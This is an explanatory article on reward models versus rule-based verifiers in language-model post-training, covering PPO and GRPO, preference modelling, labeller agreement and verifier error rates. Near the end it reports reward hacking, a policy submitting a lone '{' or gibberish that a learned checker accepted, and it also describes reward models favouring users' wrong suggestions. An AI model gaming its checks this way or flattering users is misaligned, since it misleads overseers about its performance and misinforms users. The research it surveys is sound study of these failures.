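# Human-preference reward models and rule-based rewards in language-model post-training: costs, coupling and drift

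## What the two methods have in common

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then put it through post-training, a series of stages that teach it to follow instructions. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

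Most rewards come from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which one they prefer. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to those choices and use its score as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks the answer, for instance against a known solution, and gives a fixed reward if it is correct. The two methods differ in what they cost and how they fail, but apart from how the score is produced, training is nearly the same. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named RLVR, kept the existing RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a verification function.

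### The training loop

The model in training is the policy, a word that reinforcement learning uses for whatever picks the actions. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One round of training goes like this:

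1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. The reward model or the verifier gives each rollout a reward, $r(x, y)$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with what the policy could have expected to earn on that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

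The next round starts from the updated policy, and a long run repeats the cycle thousands of times. RLHF and RLVR differ only in step 2.

Step 3 reduces noise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes the update as the direction in which to move the weights to make an answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. Suppose every answer to some prompt scores between 5 and 6. An algorithm that used the raw scores would make every answer it sampled more likely, including the poor ones, and would need many samples before the small differences showed. Subtracting the expected reward leaves only the part of the score that distinguishes the answers.

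### One prompt a program can check, and one it cannot

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives a typical arithmetic prompt: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The policy puts its final answer in a box, and a short program returns 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. A response that counts 1 as a prime reaches 78 and gets a reward of 0. But because the program checks only the box, a response that counts 9 as a prime and omits both 2 and 7 also reaches 77 and gets the full reward.

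Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made up a request for advice to resemble the prompts that OpenAI's customers typed: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." A program can count the ideas and enforce a word limit. Lambert and colleagues trained on checks of this kind, attaching constraints to ordinary instructions and writing a checking function for each type of constraint. But five lines that all read "try harder" would pass these checks. A reader has to judge whether the ideas are any good, or would suit someone who is worn out rather than bored, and a reward model is meant to imitate that judgement. It takes in the prompt and the answer and returns one number, perhaps 1.9 for a specific and sympathetic list and −0.6 for a vague one. Only the difference between two such scores is meaningful,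 because the usual (Bradley–Terry) training method fits differences.

A reward model can also score the prime-number answer, since it returns a number for any text. But its design doesn't require it to do the addition, so it could score a neatly laid-out 78 above the correct but terse 77.

Prompts whose answers can be checked automatically include some outside mathematics and exclude some within it. Programming tasks have many correct solutions, but unit tests can still check them. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because their correctness was hard to determine. As an indication of how common each kind of prompt is, Ouyang and colleagues labeled about 57% of their customers' prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming and about 18% as classification or question answering. Those prompts came from one company's users in 2022, before coding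 agents, and the mix has surely shifted since.

From here on, "rule-based reward" means a check by a program, with no neural network in it. OpenAI has also used the phrase for a different method. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for how a chatbot should refuse or comply. For example, a refusal should contain a short apology and should not be judgmental. They had a language model grade each answer against the rules, and added the weighted grades to an ordinary reward model's score. The graders are neural networks, and they can be wrong. On answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%.

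### The common objective

Whichever way the reward arises, training aims to maximise the same quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

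$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, measured in nats, is the average log-ratio over answers drawn from the policy. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. The log-ratios are then ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. If the policy has not moved, the divergence is zero. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small shifts in each of a thousand tokens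 can make a large total.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of drift, and its effect depends on the size of the reward. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned 10 points and the final 8-billion-parameter model was trained with $\beta$ = 0.05, so ten nats of drift subtracted half a point. Multiplying both the reward and $\beta$ by ten leaves the optimization problem unchanged.

Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to curb overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. Developers who use verifiers have less reason to fear that their scorer is wrong, and many now set $\beta$ to zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. Either method can be used with or without the penalty. Tülu 3 kept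 it with a verifier, and a developer could drop it with a reward model, though this would be imprudent.

### PPO and GRPO

The objective leaves open how to climb it. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token $t$ of a rollout, PPO computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's probability under the policy now to its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. It then maximises

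$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, 0.2 in Tülu 3. At that setting, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than when the policy wrote it, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once it is 20% less probable. The clip compares the policy with itself a moment earlier, so it limits a single round of updates. The KL penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference model and limits the whole run. If an implementation takes only one gradient step on each rollout, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip does nothing, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out.

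PPO normally computes the advantage using a second network, the critic, which is trained alongside the policy. At every token, the critic predicts the answer's final reward. On the prime-number prompt, its prediction might start at 0.4, rise to 0.8 once the policy has listed the eight primes correctly, and fall if the policy then makes an addition error. Tokens that turn out better than predicted get a positive advantage. A setting called λ controls how much the calculation relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 1, it ignores them, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction at that token.

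The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, since the score arrives only at the last token. DeepSeek gave these reasons in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a new algorithm without a critic, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long chains of reasoning often revise themselves, which makes half an answer a poor guide to the final reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and measures each one against the rest:

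$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the prime-number question and three of them end in 77. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (The code in Lambert's textbook uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.) Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of it. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would get +2.65. If all or none were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward.

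The same calculation works for the advice prompt. Suppose a reward model gives eight lists of career ideas the scores 1.9, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.745, so the best list gets an advantage of +1.88, the worst gets −1.48, and the list that scored 0.5 gets zero. These scores rank all eight answers, whereas the verifier could only mark answers right or wrong. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the gaps between scores. If every gap were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same, although differences that small in a reward model's score may well be noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

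PPO and GRPO can each run on either kind of reward, and developers have tried all four combinations. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with PPO and a reward model. Tülu 3 used PPO with verifiers. DeepSeek first ran GRPO on a trained reward model, in *DeepSeekMath*, and then on rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1. Near the end of R1's training, it also added a reward model trained on preference pairs.

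The choice of algorithm and its settings can by itself change the result of a comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code and the value in Tülu 3, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1, PPO nearly matched GRPO. This suggests that one setting accounted for most of the gap, and the test comes from the inventors of GRPO, who had no motive to favor PPO. An RLHF run that used PPO and a KL penalty therefore differs from a verifier run that used GRPO and no penalty in its algorithm and penalty as well as its reward, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the reward.

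### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

The history partly explains why people bundle these choices together. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, trained a reward model on rankings from about 40 contractors, and then ran PPO. Their labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and this recipe became standard after ChatGPT came out. Over the same period, researchers were also working on rewarding correct answers, and Lambert traces that work through the "self-taught reasoner" papers of 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR in November 2024, though the team had first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. By then OpenAI had previewed o1, a model trained at scale to reason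 before answering, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a full account of a similar model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained on rule-based rewards alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. RLVR then became central to post-training across the industry, usually with GRPO, but reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes some 2026 recipes that train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, ten or more in some cases, and then distil them into one.

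## How a reward model is trained from pairs of answers

The reward model that scores the lists of career ideas starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers turn it into a scorer in four steps:

1. A language model, often an earlier version of the policy, writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A person reads the answers side by side and says which is better.
3. The developers take a copy of a language model and remove its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. In its place they put a layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x, y)$, once the network has read the whole answer.
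4. They adjust the weights until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs (6 from four answers, 36 from nine). They used about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, since each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. The smaller size saved computing time, and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

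Practice has since become less strict, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass through the data sometimes helps. They also found that much of a reward model's ability comes from the language model it starts from. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Llama-based ones ten times their size.

### From choices to scores

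Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

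$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose two lists of career ideas score 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the higher-scoring list a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69 of being chosen. If the labeller chose that list, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. That factor is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring list and 0.69 if not. It is close to zero for pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin, so those pairs barely affect the model.

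If a hundred labellers compared these two lists and 69 chose the first, a gap of 0.8 between their scores would minimize the total loss. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote would be, not how much better one answer is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a bigger gap than a large improvement that divides opinion. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the network has to estimate the likely split from similar pairs.

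### Why a score has no pass mark

If the two lists scored 101.2 and 100.4, the gap and the loss would be the same. A developer could add a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt, using a different constant for each prompt, without changing the loss. Comparisons therefore fix each prompt's scores only up to a constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

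So a score of 1.2 doesn't show whether the list is acceptable, because both lists may be poor. The better of two bad answers to one prompt may also outscore the worse of two excellent answers to another. A program that checks for 77 in a box gives a 1 when the answer passes, but a reward model has no built-in pass mark, so anyone who wants one has to set it separately. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Zero then means "about as good as a person's answer" across the whole set of prompts, though not for any single prompt.

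The missing threshold matters little during reinforcement learning, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and PPO's critic can learn a constant shift in the scores. The size of the gaps between scores can matter a lot, because it affects the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore lead to different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

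Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces the reward model's score for an answer with $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The full expression for this implicit reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but that term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *RM-Bench*).

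### How far people agree

Inconsistent choices by labellers limit how consistent a reward model can be. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper from 2020, reported a similar rate, 72%. Dropping the less reliable labellers or the less confident labels from the 2020 dataset did not help and generally made the reward model worse, because even noisy labels carry information.

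These rates limit how accurately any reward model can predict labellers' choices. If every pair split the labellers 84 to 16, two labellers picked at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a random labeller 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but no model could predict their choices more than 73% of the time. Real data lies between these two cases, so the ceiling for InstructGPT's reward models was between 73% and 84%. Their accuracy was 72.4% on the labellers whose choices they had been trained on and 69.6% on other labellers, so they predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have.

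Agreement has not improved much since, although the studies differ too much to show a trend. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people on 300 pairs was close to 80%. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others, and the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements in that study were mild, with one person calling a tie and the other choosing an answer in 63% of them.

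People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the task, judging how a chatbot uses its memories of the user, depends a lot on taste. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two larger public datasets and found that the typical annotator routinely gives inconsistent ratings to similar prompts.

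One response is to have people and language models label pairs together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a widely used series of open reward models, tested several labelling methods against labels that people had verified. Language models alone matched 63–75% of these labels, and people working without language models matched 76–81%. Language models guided by human labels, with similar verified examples retrieved for each new pair, matched 84–93%. These figures measure agreement with one team's careful protocol. They show that annotators can apply a standard more consistently, but not whether users share it.

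How well current reward models predict people's choices depends heavily on the model and the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of answers where a person had picked a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner 74% of the time on coding prompts and 88% on mathematics. A public model predicted it 57% of the time on coding, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 71% on mathematics.

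Averages like these probably overstate how well a reward model performs in training, because in a GRPO run it has to distinguish between several samples from one policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ran from about 85% on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest, which were between two varied samples from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores also track human ratings less well when the answers are of similar quality or when annotators disagree.

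### What else the choices teach

People tend to choose good answers, but good answers also tend to share other traits, and training teaches the network to use any trait that helps predict the choice. Length is the best-known one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which called it an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong, and it scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

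Their benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for this by writing every right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the leading reward models of 2024 chose correctly only 46.6% of the time. According to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the best model in the later Skywork-Reward-V2 series gets 93.5% of these comparisons right, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, gets 54.8%.

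Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with either correct answers of similar length, about 170 words, or the same correct answers padded to nearly 480. An older reward model performed at chance when the answers were of similar length but favoured the padded correct answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this preference, more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

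*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and chatbots acting as judges on answers rewritten so that, as far as possible, only one trait changed. The models preferred the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. In the training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. When two answers differ only in their formatting, a reward model with even a tiny, consistent preference for lists will choose the list nearly every time. The 89.5% therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but it is little evidence that the preference is strong or that training amplified a mild human one.

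The reward models mostly matched human judgments about lists. They did worse on jargon and vagueness, where they differed from the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five traits in the study, including length and flattery, they differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Agreement with the user may be the most troubling of these biases. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five reward models they tested favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They reduced several other biases by finding the direction in the network's internal state that corresponded to each trait and removing it. This did not work for agreement, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

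The same study found that reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. It also found that scores depend slightly on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models, with correlations that average about 0.1 and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

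Correcting one bias can make another worse. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers during GRPO training, the answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has only shifted elsewhere. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened.

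### Testing on held-out pairs

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and see how good the policy is, but this is slow and expensive. Developers mostly measure accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs kept out of training in which the better answer gets the higher score.

One answer can be judged better than another because people prefer it or because it is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against both standards. The first test uses 16,038 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. For the second, the researchers had a language model answer each of a set of benchmark questions 32 times, then paired its correct answers with its incorrect ones. The best reward model at the time scored the correct answer higher in 69% of these pairs, compared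 with 46% for a baseline based only on verbosity.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is now one of the standard tests of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on them. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Picking the right answer from four is much harder than choosing from a pair. If errors were independent, a reward model that scored the right answer above a given wrong one 92% of the time would score it above all three only 78% of the time (0.92³).

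The sixth domain, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for separating correct from incorrect answers by more than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct answers. The second criterion penalises a reward model that scores "red" far above "green", which could push a policy to give the same answer every time.

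The highest-scoring reward model in the paper is an 8-billion-parameter member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series built on Llama 3.1, with an average of 84.1:

| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark separates right from wrong | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether the answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
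| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics for when to comply or refuse, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Questions written and checked by hand | 81.2 |

The Skywork model's score is still the highest among the trained reward models listed in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). A system that uses a language model to grade answers against written rubrics comes close, at 82.3.

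A reward model can average 84 on the benchmark even though labellers agree only about 73% of the time, because the benchmark's right answers mostly rest on checks of correctness or compliance rather than one person's taste. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a reward model predicts taste. A high score also doesn't rule out the biases above: in tests by Fein and colleagues, the top-scoring Skywork model sided with users' wrong suggestions 31% of the time.

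Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with the models' RewardBench 2 scores (0.87), but the scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well.

The top model is weakest at precise instruction following, where it picks the right answer about two times in three. This domain covers constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code can check without error.

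## How a rule-based reward checks an answer

A simple search can enforce a ban on the letter u, but other constraints need more decisions from the developer. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt whose answer must have exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". They had a language model judge such requirements one by one, but code could check all three by counting the lines that start with a bullet and searching for the two words. The developer has to decide whether "travelled" breaks the rule, and whether an answer that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3 or 0. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no answer meets every requirement, but it also rewards incomplete answers.

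Checking correctness is harder, because the program has to find the answer in the text and recognise it however the policy has written it.

### Mathematics: comparing with a reference answer

A mathematics verifier needs a reference answer to every question. Suppose the reference is 1/3 and the policy's response ends with 12/36 in a box. The verifier goes through four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer, here by copying the contents of the last box. If there is no box, some verifiers take the last number in the text and others return 0.
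2. It normalises the answer and the reference, for instance by removing spaces and dollar signs and typesetting all fractions the same way.
3. It tests whether the two are equivalent. Identical strings match. If the strings differ, the verifier may compare them as numbers, within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether their difference simplifies to zero.
4. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

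A verifier that only compares strings rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A verifier that compares numbers should accept it, but the software has to parse the fraction first. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a verifier that tries three comparisons in turn, and it parsed none of 2,062 unreduced fractions.

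Xin took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, and ran four verifiers on the results. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Both wrongly rejected answers mostly because of spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. The verifier that couldn't parse unreduced fractions also accepted some wrong answers. It tolerated a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more (such as 10,001 for 10,000), and none when the reference was smaller. The percentages describe the software rather than any training run, because a real policy won't write answers in all these forms equally often.

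### Code: running the program

For a programming task, the verifier extracts the code from the response, runs it in an isolated process with a time limit, and compares its output with the expected output for each test. It usually returns 1 only if every test passes. Notation stops mattering, because two programs that look nothing alike can both pass. But the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the policy writes this:

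```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [7] and 9 for [4, 9, 9]. If those are the only tests, it earns the full reward. But for [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

Gaps like this are common in real test suites. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They report that models' measured success on HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, fell by up to 19–29% when it was given 80 times as many tests. Extra tests can also be wrong. In one audit of coding tasks they cover, a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

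### How often verifiers are wrong

For mathematics, the evidence suggests that verifier-based rewards more often reject correct answers than accept incorrect ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* mentions only the acceptance of incorrect answers as a way for these rewards to fail.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 answers from language models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

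When these verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time, but they also rejected many correct answers. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, accepted 92% of the correct answers on the easiest dataset and 78% on the hardest, for an average of 86%. The two that can parse typeset mathematics averaged 92% and 93%. On a dataset of general science questions, the three accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

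One question asked for the number of points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners from n. The verifiers rejected a model's answer of $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same quantity multiplied out. They also rejected an angle given as 45° when the reference was π/4. They rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions that only those models can solve.

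Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above, which give the share of correct answers that verifiers reject. For example, a verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones would produce the same 38.5% if the policy were right 81% of the time.

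Other kinds of checker make different errors. These are some of the rates in the survey:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules, on MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| A language model, on MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| A reward model with a pass mark added (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| The original unit tests for MBPP, a set of Python problems | 15.3% | not given |

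The MBPP figure counts programs that fail a larger set of tests, but inspection showed that only about half of those that had passed the original tests were wrong. The survey also reports errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

### A language model as a second check

Because the rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept them as the first check and passed only the rejected answers to a language model. They first used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the fixed set of answers, this hybrid accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone did. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, fell to 95% on the hardest dataset and stayed near 99% on the others.

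They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. For general science, they used a second checker, trained by other researchers. The policy scored 45.0 with this checker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 41.4 with the rules alone. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably slightly too high. The gain over the rules alone is larger where the rules reject more correct answers, as one would expect.

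Next, they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter checker on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it was worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps the rewards jumped, while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish as its final answer, and the checker accepted both. The run's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the average with the rules alone, and accuracy then collapsed.

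Huang and colleagues then tested several checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer. The original model accepted empty symbols such as "{" 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned model accepted them 29.5% of the time, so fine-tuning had not created the weakness. The policy never exploited the original model in training, and the researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to do so.

The most robust checkers were two from the xVerify series, which output a verdict without writing out any reasoning. They accepted at most about 1% of fake answers of the kinds reported in detail. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They may be more robust because a checker that writes out its reasoning can be misled partway through, for example by an answer that begins by asserting that it is correct.

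### What random errors do to the training signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of correct ones, and that these errors are otherwise random. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The string-matching verifier in Huang and colleagues' tests had roughly $a$ = 0.02 and $b$ = 0.14, which gives an expected reward of 0.02 + 0.84$p$. A policy that is right half the time earns 0.44 on average, and one that is always right earns 0.86, so training still pushes towards correct answers. The constant 0.02 drops out when the algorithm subtracts the expected reward, and the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.84. Training would push towards wrong answers only if $a + b$ were greater than 1, meaning that the verifier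 was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

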